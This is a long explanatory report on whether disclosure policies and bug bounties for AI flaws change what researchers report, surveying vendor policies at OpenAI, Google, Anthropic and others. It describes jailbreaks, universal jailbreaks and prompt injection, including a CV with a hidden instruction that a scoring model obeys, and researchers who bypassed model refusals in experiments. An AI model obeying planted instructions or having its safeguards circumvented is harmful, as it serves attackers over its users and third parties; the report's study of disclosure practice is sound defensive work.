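# Do published disclosure norms for AI vulnerabilities change what researchers report and how safe systems become?

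## Disclosure norms and the effects claimed for them

AI developers, evaluators and bug bounty platforms publish rules for outsiders who find something wrong with an AI system. The rules cover what an outsider may test, where to send a report, when to go public and what the recipient will do in return. Most are adapted from rules for ordinary software, where researchers and vendors have argued over disclosure for more than thirty years. Supporters of these norms expect researchers to report more of the flaws they find and systems to become safer as a result.

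Disclosure norms could plausibly change both what researchers report and how safe AI systems become, but there are almost no measurements of either effect. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) survey the policies of 264 AI vendors. They cite studies in which bug bounties led researchers to report more vulnerabilities in ordinary software, but consider it unclear whether bounties work the same way for AI. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a tool that sends one flaw report to many recipients, and they leave its effect on reporting rates to future research. The evidence for AI is mostly inventories of policies, conversations with researchers and individual cases.

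### Four kinds of failure

An AI flaw is any reportable failure of an AI system, whether a security hole or unsafe, biased or false behaviour. For example, a translation tool has a flaw if it turns every doctor into "he" and every nurse into "she". Researchers disagree about how to decide what counts as a failure. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, count unexpected behaviour that falls outside the model's defined intent and scope, so the decision depends heavily on how fully the developer has written down that intent. Longpre and colleagues also count breaches of an implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This lets an outsider report a harm that the developer never thought to forbid, but it also gives the two sides more to disagree about.

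A security vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A chat service that shows one customer the titles of another customer's conversations has a conventional vulnerability, and any security team will know how to handle a report of it.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should block. For example, if an AI homework tutor has a safeguard against writing pupils' essays, a pupil who gets an essay by rewording the request has jailbroken it. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests.

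In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV asking for approval, and the model treats it as an instruction.

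The terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" are used loosely. MLCommons, an industry body that builds AI benchmarks, describes jailbreaking as prompt injection in which the user supplies the instructions. Distinguishing the two is useful for disclosure because they harm different people. Prompt injection has an obvious victim, such as a recruiter whose system now follows someone else's instructions. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and any harm falls on third parties. Piao and colleagues report that one reason Google gives for rejecting jailbreak reports is that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session.

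### What a finder can do

Someone who finds a flaw can stay silent, publish at once, or tell the developer privately and publish after a fix or an agreed period.

A finder who stays silent loses nothing, but the flaw remains. Silence protects users only until someone else finds the same flaw, which security researchers call independent rediscovery. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) argue in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that the weakness exists in the system whether or not anyone publishes it, so hiding it does not stop a malicious party from finding it.

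Immediate publication, or full disclosure, warns everyone and lets other designers learn from the mistake, but it also alerts attackers, who may exploit the flaw before the developer fixes it. Coordinated disclosure emerged as a compromise. The finder notifies the developer privately and publishes later, and the time between the two is called the disclosure window. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), this window lasted a few months under the older software norms, and the finder could still privately warn other affected parties during it. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University (CERT/CC) has acted as a go-between when a vulnerability affects several vendors.

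In practice, AI disclosure is less orderly than these options. Shayne Longpre, in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), describes finders who either email the developer and hear nothing more or shame the developer on social media, neither of which ensures a fix. Some tell only one developer when other developers' systems share the flaw. Others sign a non-disclosure agreement to enter a bounty programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that these agreements run indefinitely, so the finder reports privately but gives up publishing later. They have a stake in the matter because they test models and report jailbreaks themselves, but the terms they quote from Anthropic's programme do bar participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks outside it without the company's consent.

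Several instruments can influence the finder's choice. The most basic is the disclosure policy, a published statement of what outsiders may test, how they should report and what the recipient promises. A bug bounty adds payment for valid reports. OpenAI has run one for security vulnerabilities since April 2023 and, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, opened another in March 2026 for abuse and safety risks that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. The newer bounty excludes general jailbreaks without demonstrable safety or abuse impact. OpenAI runs separate campaigns for some dangerous jailbreaks, which researchers must apply to join. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), for example, asked for a universal jailbreak against biological and chemical safeguards.

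A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, report or suspend researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. HackerOne (2026), a bounty platform, published a standard version for AI research, which binds only the organisations that adopt it.

Other norms come from researchers' own professional communities and employers. Academics need to publish, so a conference that asks in its ethics rules whether they warned the developer has leverage over them that no vendor has. Hall and colleagues describe a security community that expects papers on attacks to include mitigations and prefers staged disclosure. Firms that look for flaws also write their own policies. HiddenLayer's *Responsible disclosure policy*, for example, sets out how the AI security company approaches a vendor after finding a flaw. MLCommons withholds the specific attacks in its jailbreak benchmark, which keeps them from people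 who would misuse them. It also anonymises the results, so customers cannot learn which models did badly.

### From a published policy to less harm

Longpre and Appel argue in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers do not report the flaws they find because they lack legal protection and a proper reporting channel, and that companies cannot fix flaws they never hear about. HackerOne presents its safe harbour as a way to find and fix AI risks faster. For a policy to make systems safer, a developer must publish it, a researcher must learn of it and report a flaw, the developer must triage the report and fix the flaw, and the fix must reduce harm. The policy directly affects the early steps but has much less influence on the later ones.

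A disclosure policy can change what researchers report only if they know about it and can tell that it covers the flaw they found. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in mid-2025 and found that many of the AI flaw researchers they spoke to did not know of the reporting routes at OpenAI and Anthropic. These researchers already worked on AI flaws, so the wider field probably knows less. Developers also often keep two or three addresses for different kinds of report.

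A researcher who knows where to send a report must still decide that it is worth the trouble. Reporting takes hours, carries some risk of a suspended account or a lawyer's letter, and may mean giving up the right to publish. The reasons to report are money, credit and the hope of a fix. A policy increases reporting only if it persuades someone who would otherwise have stayed silent or gone public, so what would have happened without the policy matters more than the number of reports received. A policy can also backfire. A researcher who reads that jailbreaks are out of scope may post one on social media instead of reporting it.

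The recipient then triages reports, sorting them by validity, severity and ownership. Triage works if the recipient can reproduce the problem and get it to a team that can act, but reports often lack the information this requires. Claude, for instance, is available in several versions and modes, through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which of these a report concerns, while most forms have a set field for the model's name and little else. Reports can also get no human reply. Barton-Cooper writes that in October 2025 he sent a universal jailbreak to the address that xAI (now SpaceXAI) gives for model issues and received only an automated reply. This is one case, told by the person who sent the report, but it shows how a company can publish an address without having a working process behind it.

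Remediation means a change that removes a flaw or makes it materially harder to exploit. The developer needs a workable fix, a team responsible for the problem and a reason to spend the money. A developer may accept a report as valid but leave the flaw in place, or block the reported wording but not close variants.

A fix prevents harm only if somebody would have exploited the flaw and cannot switch to another one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. With so many available, closing one jailbreak barely inconveniences an attacker, though closing a whole class of them might hinder them more.

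### One hundred flaws

Suppose outsiders find 100 flaws in a year and report 40 of them. The developer accepts 20 of those reports as valid and in scope, and fixes 10 of the flaws. If a better policy doubles reporting to 80, and the developer still accepts half of the reports and fixes half of what it accepts, fixes also double, to 20. But the developer may have a small triage team, or a scope rule that excludes most of the new reports. If it can accept only 24 reports a year and still fixes half of them, fixes rise only to 12.

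| Scenario | Reported | Accepted | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Reporting doubles, no cap on acceptance | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Reporting doubles, acceptance capped at 24 | 80 | 24 | 12 |
| Reporting unchanged, three quarters of accepted flaws fixed | 40 | 20 | 15 |

With the cap on acceptances, forty extra reports lead to two extra fixes. The developer would do better to fix more of the flaws it has already accepted than to seek more reports. The number of fixes is *f* × min(*a* × *r* × *N*, *C*), where *N* is the number of flaws found, *r* is the share reported, *a* is the share of reports that merit acceptance, *C* is the cap on acceptances and *f* is the share of accepted flaws that are fixed. Once *a* × *r* × *N* exceeds *C*, raising *r* adds no fixes.

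The count can understate or overstate the reduction in harm. A developer with 80 reports to choose from can fix the 24 worst, so harm may fall by more than the count of two extra fixes reflects. A flood of weak reports can have the opposite effect by burying the serious ones. *N* is not fixed either. Longpre and Appel note that terms of service against reverse engineering or automated data collection can deter people from looking for flaws, so a safe harbour may raise the number found as well as the share reported. The counterfactual also applies to the first 40 reports. If 32 of them would have arrived without a policy, the policy accounts for eight reports and, at the same rates, two fixes.

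### Why a model is not ordinary code

Much of the evidence on disclosure comes from ordinary software, so its relevance depends on how closely AI models resemble that software. Piao and colleagues describe one view in the security field, which holds that if a command leaks private data, it makes no difference whether it went through a database or a language model. That is a sound rule for deciding whether to accept a report, but it helps less with reproducing, repairing and containing the flaw, where models behave differently from ordinary software.

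A model's output is probabilistic, so the same input can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, whereas a conventional bug either works or doesn't. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Users expect it to miss some messages, so a report of one missed email is nearly worthless, while a report of a repeatable way around the filter is valuable. Some failures are so bad that a single instance is enough. For cases in between, the finder needs statistics, so Longpre and Appel want reports on model outputs to state how often the bad output appears. Developers can turn down a good report with the excuse that the system is performing within its normal error rate.

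AI vulnerabilities also differ from conventional ones in how they can be repaired. David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. Programmers can fix the cause of SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data separate. A language model doesn't enforce that separation; it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. The remaining options are filters, further training, and limits on what the system may do after reading untrusted material. Filters for known phrases fail because attackers can keep rewording their prompts.

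Google holds that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave respond that some methods block a whole class of them from a few examples. Both may be right if developers can block each class quickly but attackers can keep finding new ones. Either way, whoever finds a jailbreak has trouble checking whether it has been fixed. Cattell and colleagues note that users of a hosted service cannot see which version they are using, and that after a fix nobody outside the company can reproduce the original problem.

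Some flaws are transferable, meaning that a flaw found in one AI system also works against others, often because the systems share similar training data or designs. CERT/CC exists partly because ordinary software has shared components too, but with AI the finder may not know whom to tell. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that telling a dozen organisations about one flaw could take a day or more of form-filling. Their tool should shorten that, though at its release in July 2026 it delivered reports to only a few recipients. Transfer also complicates the disclosure window, because if the finder publishes when the first developer has a fix, every slower developer's users are exposed.

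Released weights are the hardest case for disclosure norms. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can keep a copy. The developer can release a safer version but cannot recall the old one or force a filter on whoever runs it. Old copies of ordinary software also linger, but their owners usually want the patch because they are the ones at risk. A company that runs an open model and fears prompt injection will update for the same reason. Someone who keeps a model to jailbreak it has good reason not to update, so no disclosure window, however long, will get the flaw that allows the jailbreak fixed in that copy.

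## What published AI disclosure policies cover

In a survey of vendors' policies presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Piao and colleagues found that more than a third of AI vendors have no public channel for reports and fewer than one in five mention AI in their policies. The vendors that do mention AI mostly seek reports of leaked data and unauthorised actions, and most of those that take a position on jailbreaks reject reports of them.

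### How the survey worked

Piao and colleagues took the product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, publishes for nine categories of AI product. They merged the entries by company and got 264 vendors, from model developers such as OpenAI to makers of coding assistants and data science platforms. They left out consultancies and companies that only put a chatbot on their website.

The study looked for a disclosure policy from each of 264 vendors. It covered security.txt files (where websites list their security contacts), the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, ordinary web searches, and then the company's own site. It found a policy or at least a contact for 168 vendors and nothing for the other 96, or 36%. It may have missed a few channels, but a researcher with a flaw to report would probably have missed them too. About 40% of all the vendors ran a bug bounty, 16% had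 a policy that offered no payment, and another 21 vendors gave only a contact address.

The team split each document into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour, and searched it for AI terms. Forty-eight vendors, or 18% of the sample, mentioned AI flaws. Two researchers independently labelled 100 of the 422 AI-related passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). One of them labelled the rest. The team also compared archived versions of the 48 vendors' policies to see when the AI-related text changed.

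Disclosure policies differ widely between types of vendor. Among companies that provide generative models, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no way to report anything, whereas 68% of data science and machine learning platforms had no reporting channel. The overall figure of 36% without a channel therefore overstates how often providers of the best-known chatbots lack one. The survey covers only public text up to August 2025, so it excludes the rules of invitation-only programmes and any later changes.

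### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 vendors proactive because they tell researchers how to report at least some AI flaws. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage AI reports and explain what they want, often with examples or a separate severity scale. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, simply add AI products or types of attack to their existing lists. The remaining eight, which then included OpenAI, kept AI issues out of their reward programmes but offered an unpaid way to report them, such as a form or an email address.

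The largest group, 115 vendors, accepts reports but has added nothing about AI to its policies. For 49 of them, the bounty platform that hosts the policy has put AI categories on its submission form, so a researcher can tick a box for an AI flaw without knowing whether the vendor will accept the report. The vendor may well accept it. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had no AI terms in its policy but still patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

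The other 103 vendors are called "restrictive", a misleading label for most of them. Only seven refuse AI reports outright. Tripadvisor, for example, rules out attacks on its AI systems, while the bank Nubank describes its exclusion as temporary. The other 96 have no channel for any kind of report and may never have made a decision about AI. The profiles also don't quite match the rest of the paper, because the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53, while the paper counts only 48 vendors as mentioning AI.

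### Safe harbours and response times

Vendors whose policies mention AI tend to promise researchers more. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't. Commitments on how quickly the vendor will respond appeared in 65% and 31%, respectively. Some vendors commit to a fixed period such as 90 days, while others promise only to reply "as soon as possible".

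Few vendors mention AI, so the high percentages represent few companies. By those percentages, about 32 vendors that mention AI offer a safe harbour, as do about 22 that don't mention it. Together they make up roughly a fifth of the full sample of 264. About a quarter make any commitment on response times.

Large companies with experienced security teams tend to have fuller policies on everything, and Piao and colleagues found that vendors with more advanced documents were more likely to mention AI. The gap therefore doesn't show that writing about AI leads a company to treat researchers better. A safe harbour written for network testing may not cover someone testing a model's behaviour. Whether these promises make researchers more willing to report is a separate question.

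### Which flaws vendors accept

The survey found 140 statements specifying whether a type of AI flaw is in scope, and 94 of them include the flaw. Some of the percentages Piao and colleagues give differ between passages, so the counts are more reliable.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Unauthorised actions | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
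| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false output presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors readily accept reports of people accessing data or taking actions without permission. They also accept reports of model extraction, which threatens their own intellectual property. They are much less willing to accept reports about what a model says. Only 11 vendors, all large companies, take any position on jailbreaking, so their three-to-eight split is weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

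AI flaws that are in scope may not earn high rewards either. The survey found public reward information for AI flaws in 33 bounties. Twenty paid the same rates as for other vulnerabilities, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for its most serious conventional vulnerabilities.

### Why vendors turn away jailbreaks and harmful output

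Piao and colleagues also counted the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI flaws. Eight vendors wanted a demonstrable impact, and seven regarded the behaviour as expected. Five cited problems with reproducing the flaw, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they couldn't patch it. Amazon, for instance, treats some harmful output as a responsible-use issue with no clear effect on an application's security.

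Google's explanation is the most detailed. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, from late 2024, gives two reasons besides the point that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session. First, Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to decide whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same flaw. Second, a model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so fully mitigating them may be infeasible.

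Duplicate reports are a good reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but not a reason to refuse to read about them. The argument that there are infinitely many jailbreaks is weaker, because a developer can make a system safer without making it perfect. Google concedes in the same post that jailbreaks do real harm. The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session holds when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, but not when the output helps the user hurt somebody else.

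Piao and colleagues took their title from another Google sentence, in the *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. There, Google contrasts security vulnerabilities, which need a fix, with abuse risks, which are often inherent to a product feature. For abuse risks, it concludes that it should often keep the feature and add protections against large-scale misuse. Piao and colleagues quote Google's wording as a typical reason for excluding harmful content, but on Google's page it introduces a programme that pays for reports of abuse risks. A vendor can therefore pay for reports of new cases even if it believes it will never fully remove the risk.

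OpenAI and Anthropic avoid most of these objections by paying only for universal jailbreaks on a set topic. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives accepted participants a list of harmful biological questions and pays according to how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. The fixed list makes a jailbreak easier to reproduce, and the scoring measures its severity, but Anthropic still has to judge whether the jailbreak is new. The program also covers only one subject and is open only to people Anthropic has accepted.

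### Whether AI flaws need their own rules

Security researchers who judge a flaw by the damage it does, regardless of the technique behind it, can argue that existing policies already cover AI flaws. Vendors seem to agree, since they put AI flaws in scope in 29 of the 32 cases where they describe them by the security protection that fails, such as control over access to data. The existing reporting process also has trained staff, a severity scale and a budget. A separate list of AI attacks goes out of date quickly and may lead a vendor to reject a flaw that nobody had named when it wrote the list. Piao and colleagues found five vendors that accepted only well-known types of AI attack.

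Supporters of this view can also explain why vendors leave harmful output out of their disclosure policies. As Piao and colleagues point out, nobody expects a spell checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter. On this view, AI has changed how much harm people expect a product to prevent, and that is a question for product and safety teams.

The argument for separate rules starts from failures that break no security protection. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people in a mental health crisis, no one has broken in and no data has leaked, so a security team that correctly follows its own rules will close the report. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee would compare the behaviour with the model's stated purpose and look for a pattern, but an ordinary vulnerability form covers neither.

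According to Longpre and Appel's summary, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and 33 co-authors, 2025) argues that developers should widen their programmes to include safety and trustworthiness, protect people who test in good faith and let them report anonymously. An email address isn't enough, because the finder needs to work with the developer while the developer reproduces and fixes the flaw. The paper also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to everyone affected, including model developers, hosting services and app makers, and set a waiting period before publication. The centre would be most useful for transferable flaws, which no single company's policy can handle well.

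The two sides largely agree about a prompt injection that leaks someone's email, but they disagree about failures where the vendor's systems work as designed and the harm falls on a user or a third party. The case for separate rules is stronger for these failures, because the finder needs to know where to send the report, how often the behaviour must occur and whether the safe harbour applies, and a standard security policy doesn't cover any of this.

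Piao and colleagues suggest that most vendors think existing policies are enough, since 82% have no AI-specific terms, but many of them may never have considered the question. What large developers do is better evidence. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all set up separate routes for reporting AI flaws, though they use them partly to keep complaints about model behaviour out of the security queue. These arrangements fall well short of what Longpre and his co-authors want.

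### The rules at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI's security bounty terms on Bugcrowd exclude jailbreaks and hallucinations because they are not discrete bugs that the company can fix directly. OpenAI asks researchers to report them through a separate form and does not pay for these reports. Its safe harbour still covers research on model issues if the research follows the policy.

OpenAI's (2026) Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March, pays for prompt injections that take over a victim's agent (an AI system that acts on the user's behalf) and make it do something harmful or leak private information. The attack must work at least half the time. The programme also covers agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's own site at scale, leaks of its proprietary information, and ways around its account restrictions. OpenAI may pay for other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and can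 be fixed in discrete steps. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

The 50% threshold saves staff from chasing flaws that they can't reproduce. Google says that when a reported input doesn't work, its staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong or the flaw appears once in a hundred attempts. But the threshold also excludes some serious flaws. A malicious instruction that reaches 10,000 people's agents and works on 5% of them would hijack 500 agents, but its success rate would be far below the threshold.

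In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its private biology campaign into a permanent programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. From 28 July, the programme covered only GPT-5.6.

Google first announced rewards for AI flaws in 2023 and moved them into a dedicated programme in October 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the programme covers flaws in which interaction with a generative AI system is essential. Google rewards reports of unauthorised ("rogue") actions, theft of sensitive data, model theft and help with phishing. Prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. Since prompt injection can make an assistant take a rogue action, the exclusion most likely means that Google pays for the consequence of an injection but not for merely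 showing that a model follows planted instructions.

Google's AI bug bounty programme excludes complaints about content, which Google directs to the feedback buttons in its products. It also excludes jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. A year earlier, Google had acknowledged that researchers wanted jailbreaks included and planned to give some of them grants to study the problem. Google then created the programme and clarified the rewards, as its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes, but still left jailbreaks out.

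Anthropic's public bounty has a similar scope. Under the terms of 7 May 2026, Anthropic accepts vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code, and asks people to email it about jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. It promises to acknowledge submissions within three business days. On the same day, Anthropic (2026) closed its separate unpaid programme for disclosing security vulnerabilities and redirected those reports to the bounty, but jailbreaks remained out of scope.

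In its general *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic excludes adversarial testing of its models but welcomes reports of jailbreaks, which go to a different email address from the one in its bounty. It also promises not to take legal action over research that complies with the policy. A researcher can't tell from this wording whether the promise covers the testing that found the jailbreak. OpenAI's policy is clearer because it explicitly extends its safe harbour to model issues.

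Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks in the private programme with the biological questions. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced an earlier round, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that paid up to $25,000. The $35,000 programme is ongoing and also aims to give people a legitimate way to report jailbreaks that are already public.

| Company | Route for an ordinary jailbreak | Paid route for a universal jailbreak | When a finder may publish |
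|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unpaid form | Private biology programme, up to $50,000 | Security bounty: once OpenAI agrees, which it aims to do within 90 days |
| Google | Feedback button in the product | None in the public AI programme | After reasonable notice, with time for a fix if the finder wants a reward |
| Anthropic | Email | Private biology programme, up to $35,000 | Public bounty: once Anthropic confirms in writing; private programme: only with its consent |

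The policies differ more in their publication terms than in their scope. Google says it buys "bugs, not silence" and doesn't try to control what researchers disclose. Anthropic also supports publication in principle and lets researchers report similar flaws to other companies, but its public bounty sets no deadline for the company to agree to publication. OpenAI aims for 90 days, but researchers must keep the details confidential until the company authorises their release.

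### An evaluator's policy

Organisations that test AI systems can set their own disclosure terms instead of accepting the developer's. Transluce, a nonprofit research organisation, did so in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, issued on 27 August 2026. Transluce promises to tell developers about most security vulnerabilities before it publishes, and will generally wait no more than 60 days if the affected system is publicly available. They can agree to a longer period if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. The developer cannot extend the period simply by withholding permission, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can under their bounty rules.

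Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability is broader than those companies' definitions in that it includes universal jailbreaks and a few other severe weaknesses in safeguards. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its security bounty because, it says, it can't fix them directly. Transluce requires that a flaw be reproducible, widely agreed to be undesirable and useful to malicious people in the near term, and that it have a feasible technical fix. If a developer persuaded Transluce that no fix was feasible for a jailbreak, the jailbreak would no longer fit the definition, and the 60-day limit might not apply.

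Most problems with a model's behaviour fall into a separate category, behavioural flaws, which includes flattery of users, deception, manipulation and bad responses to people with mental health problems. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before it publishes. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy helps or harms the public. The reasoning is sensible because an attacker gains little from learning that a chatbot flatters people, while a customer could use the information to choose another product. But deciding case by case means a developer can't know in advance whether it will get any warning.

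Transluce may also refuse advance notice to developers that retaliate against researchers or lack a reasonable policy with a safe harbour. This gives developers a reason to publish one and protect researchers, although one evaluator's threat is unlikely to change a large company's behaviour by itself. Some exceptions weaken Transluce's commitment to publish. It may withhold dangerous details, especially when nobody can patch the flaw, as with models whose weights are public. It may also sign a non-disclosure agreement to get privileged access to a system, and that agreement can override Transluce's policy.

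The policy also connects Transluce to AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. According to Transluce, requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and implement a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover during evaluations. Transluce mentions no deadline in the requirement, so another evaluator might comply with a much longer disclosure window than Transluce's. AEF-1 could still make disclosure policies more common among evaluators, who find flaws as part of their job and already have a professional reason to report them.

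### Policies mostly followed the problems

Piao and colleagues identified 205 AI-related policy changes at 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025. The first came in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product. Changes remained rare until 2023, when seven companies updated their AI terms. At least twenty did so in 2024, and more than fifteen in the first eight months of 2025. Of the changes, 38% dealt with what was in scope or eligible and 19% with what was not, so some narrowed what researchers could report.

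Researchers began asking whether machine learning could be secure in 2006, and the incident data for the surveyed vendors goes back to 2012. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The years 2023 and 2024 account for 70% of AI mentions in the policies, compared with 45% of the incidents and 46% of the academic papers.

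Companies were also slow to pay for jailbreaks. People were sharing jailbreaks widely soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no tech company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot output. Anthropic was just starting to test one.

Asana seems to be an exception. Piao and colleagues say it began accepting reports of prompt injection in 2020. But they date the change to March in one passage and June in another, and both dates are more than two years before the surge of public discussion they describe. The date may be an error in the archived copies, so this case is weak evidence that vendors sometimes act before a problem is widely known.

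This order of events makes it hard to credit policies with any later rise in reports. Suppose a vendor receives 10 AI reports one year, 20 the next and 40 in the year it publishes a policy. The policy may not have caused the second doubling, since reports had also doubled the year before. More people used AI products in 2023 and 2024, and more researchers studied them, so reports would probably have risen at many companies whatever their policies.

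Reports and outside pressure can also lead companies to write policies. Google (2023) presented its first AI rewards as part of fulfilling commitments it made at the White House that July. It based its 2025 programme on feedback from people already reporting AI flaws to it. A company that writes a policy because it is receiving many reports will continue to receive many even if the policy has no effect.

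The date of a policy may not mark when a vendor began accepting AI flaws. Cursor fixed one without mentioning AI in its policy, and other vendors may have done the same for years before they updated theirs. At such a company, the new policy may not have immediately changed how it treated researchers who reported these flaws.

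## How often researchers report the flaws they find

Nobody knows what share of AI flaws researchers report, because the flaws they find and never mention go unrecorded. Published papers are the best available evidence, since researchers who are about to make a flaw public can easily add a sentence about whether they warned the developer. Two reviews have checked AI papers for such a sentence and found it in almost none.

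### Eighty papers and no declared disclosure

Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, reviewed 80 papers on the security of natural language processing (NLP), the field that includes language models. They searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of peer-reviewed NLP research, for "security" combined with terms for attacks. These included "adversarial" (inputs altered to make a model go wrong), "backdoor" (a hidden trigger planted in a model) and "inversion" (recovering private data from a model). They chose the relevant papers by title, or by abstract if the title was unclear. Sixty of the papers date from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024.

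To code a paper for coordinated disclosure, the team read its introduction, conclusion, footnotes, and any sections on ethics or limitations. If they found nothing, they searched the full text for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company". If that also turned up nothing, they coded the paper as "no". They coded all 80 papers as "no". In 41 of them, the authors didn't discuss ethics at all.

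This method captures only what authors wrote, so a researcher who emailed Google but left it out of the paper is counted the same as one who told nobody. Lent and colleagues acknowledge this by concluding only that no authors reported whether they had tried to coordinate.

Many of the authors also had no obvious developer to tell. Some attacked simple models they had trained themselves, and others used BERT and RoBERTa, older models that Google and Meta released for anyone to download. The sample also includes papers that only propose defences, whose authors may have had no new flaw to report. Lent and colleagues respond that BERT and RoBERTa are still heavily used, so it would have been reasonable to contact Google and Meta. They add that authors who tested newer proprietary models, such as OpenAI's, didn't mention contacting anyone either.

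The strength of the result depends on how many of the 80 papers had something to report, a number the review doesn't include. If all 80 did, finding no declarations would make a true rate above about 4% unlikely (at the usual 95% level). If only 10 did, the true rate could be as high as 26% at the same level.

The sample is fairly representative of its field. Lent and colleagues estimate that it covers at least 35% of the security papers at the main NLP venues. It is less informative about jailbreaks, which weren't among the search terms, and it excludes preprints, where much of the work on attack methods appears. Coordinated disclosure does happen in this field, though. Lent and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI about a way to extract part of one of its models and published only after the company had responded and reduced the risk.

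### Researchers who reported a vulnerability but not a jailbreak

The second review separates papers with something to report from the rest. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) reviewed 54 papers, published between 2023 and 2026, on AI agents that try to break into computer systems on their own, as a hired security tester would. A database search produced 35 of the papers, and the other 19 are preprints that cite either of two early papers in the field. The review includes only papers whose main contribution was a working agent that the authors had tested.

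Happe and Cito coded two kinds of disclosure separately. For papers whose authors had found a new vulnerability in someone's software, they checked whether the paper documented a report to the vendor. For papers whose authors had deliberately bypassed a language model's safeguards, they checked whether the authors told the model's provider. They coded papers with neither as "not applicable". Happe coded the papers and discussed the hard cases with Cito. As a check, they also had two language models code every paper, and reviewed all the disagreements themselves.

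Only one paper contained a new vulnerability, and its authors reported it to the vendor. In nine papers (17%), the researchers jailbroke a model, and none of them mentioned telling the provider. In three papers, the researchers did contact a provider, but about dangerous capabilities they had observed, not a jailbreak.

Nine papers and one paper are tiny samples, but the difference makes sense. These researchers work in computer security, where reporting a vulnerability is routine. Happe and Cito think the researchers regard a jailbreak as a by-product. When the model refuses to attack a test machine, the researchers get round the refusal and carry on with the experiment. Vendors' policies may also have discouraged them from reporting jailbreaks, since most policies that take a position on such reports reject them. The review can't show which explanation matters more.

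Disclosure statements are much more common in general computer security. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, read all 1,154 papers from four leading security conferences in 2024 and found that 257 (22%) mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. The rate among researchers who found a flaw must be higher, since many of the other papers contained only proofs, system designs or detection methods.

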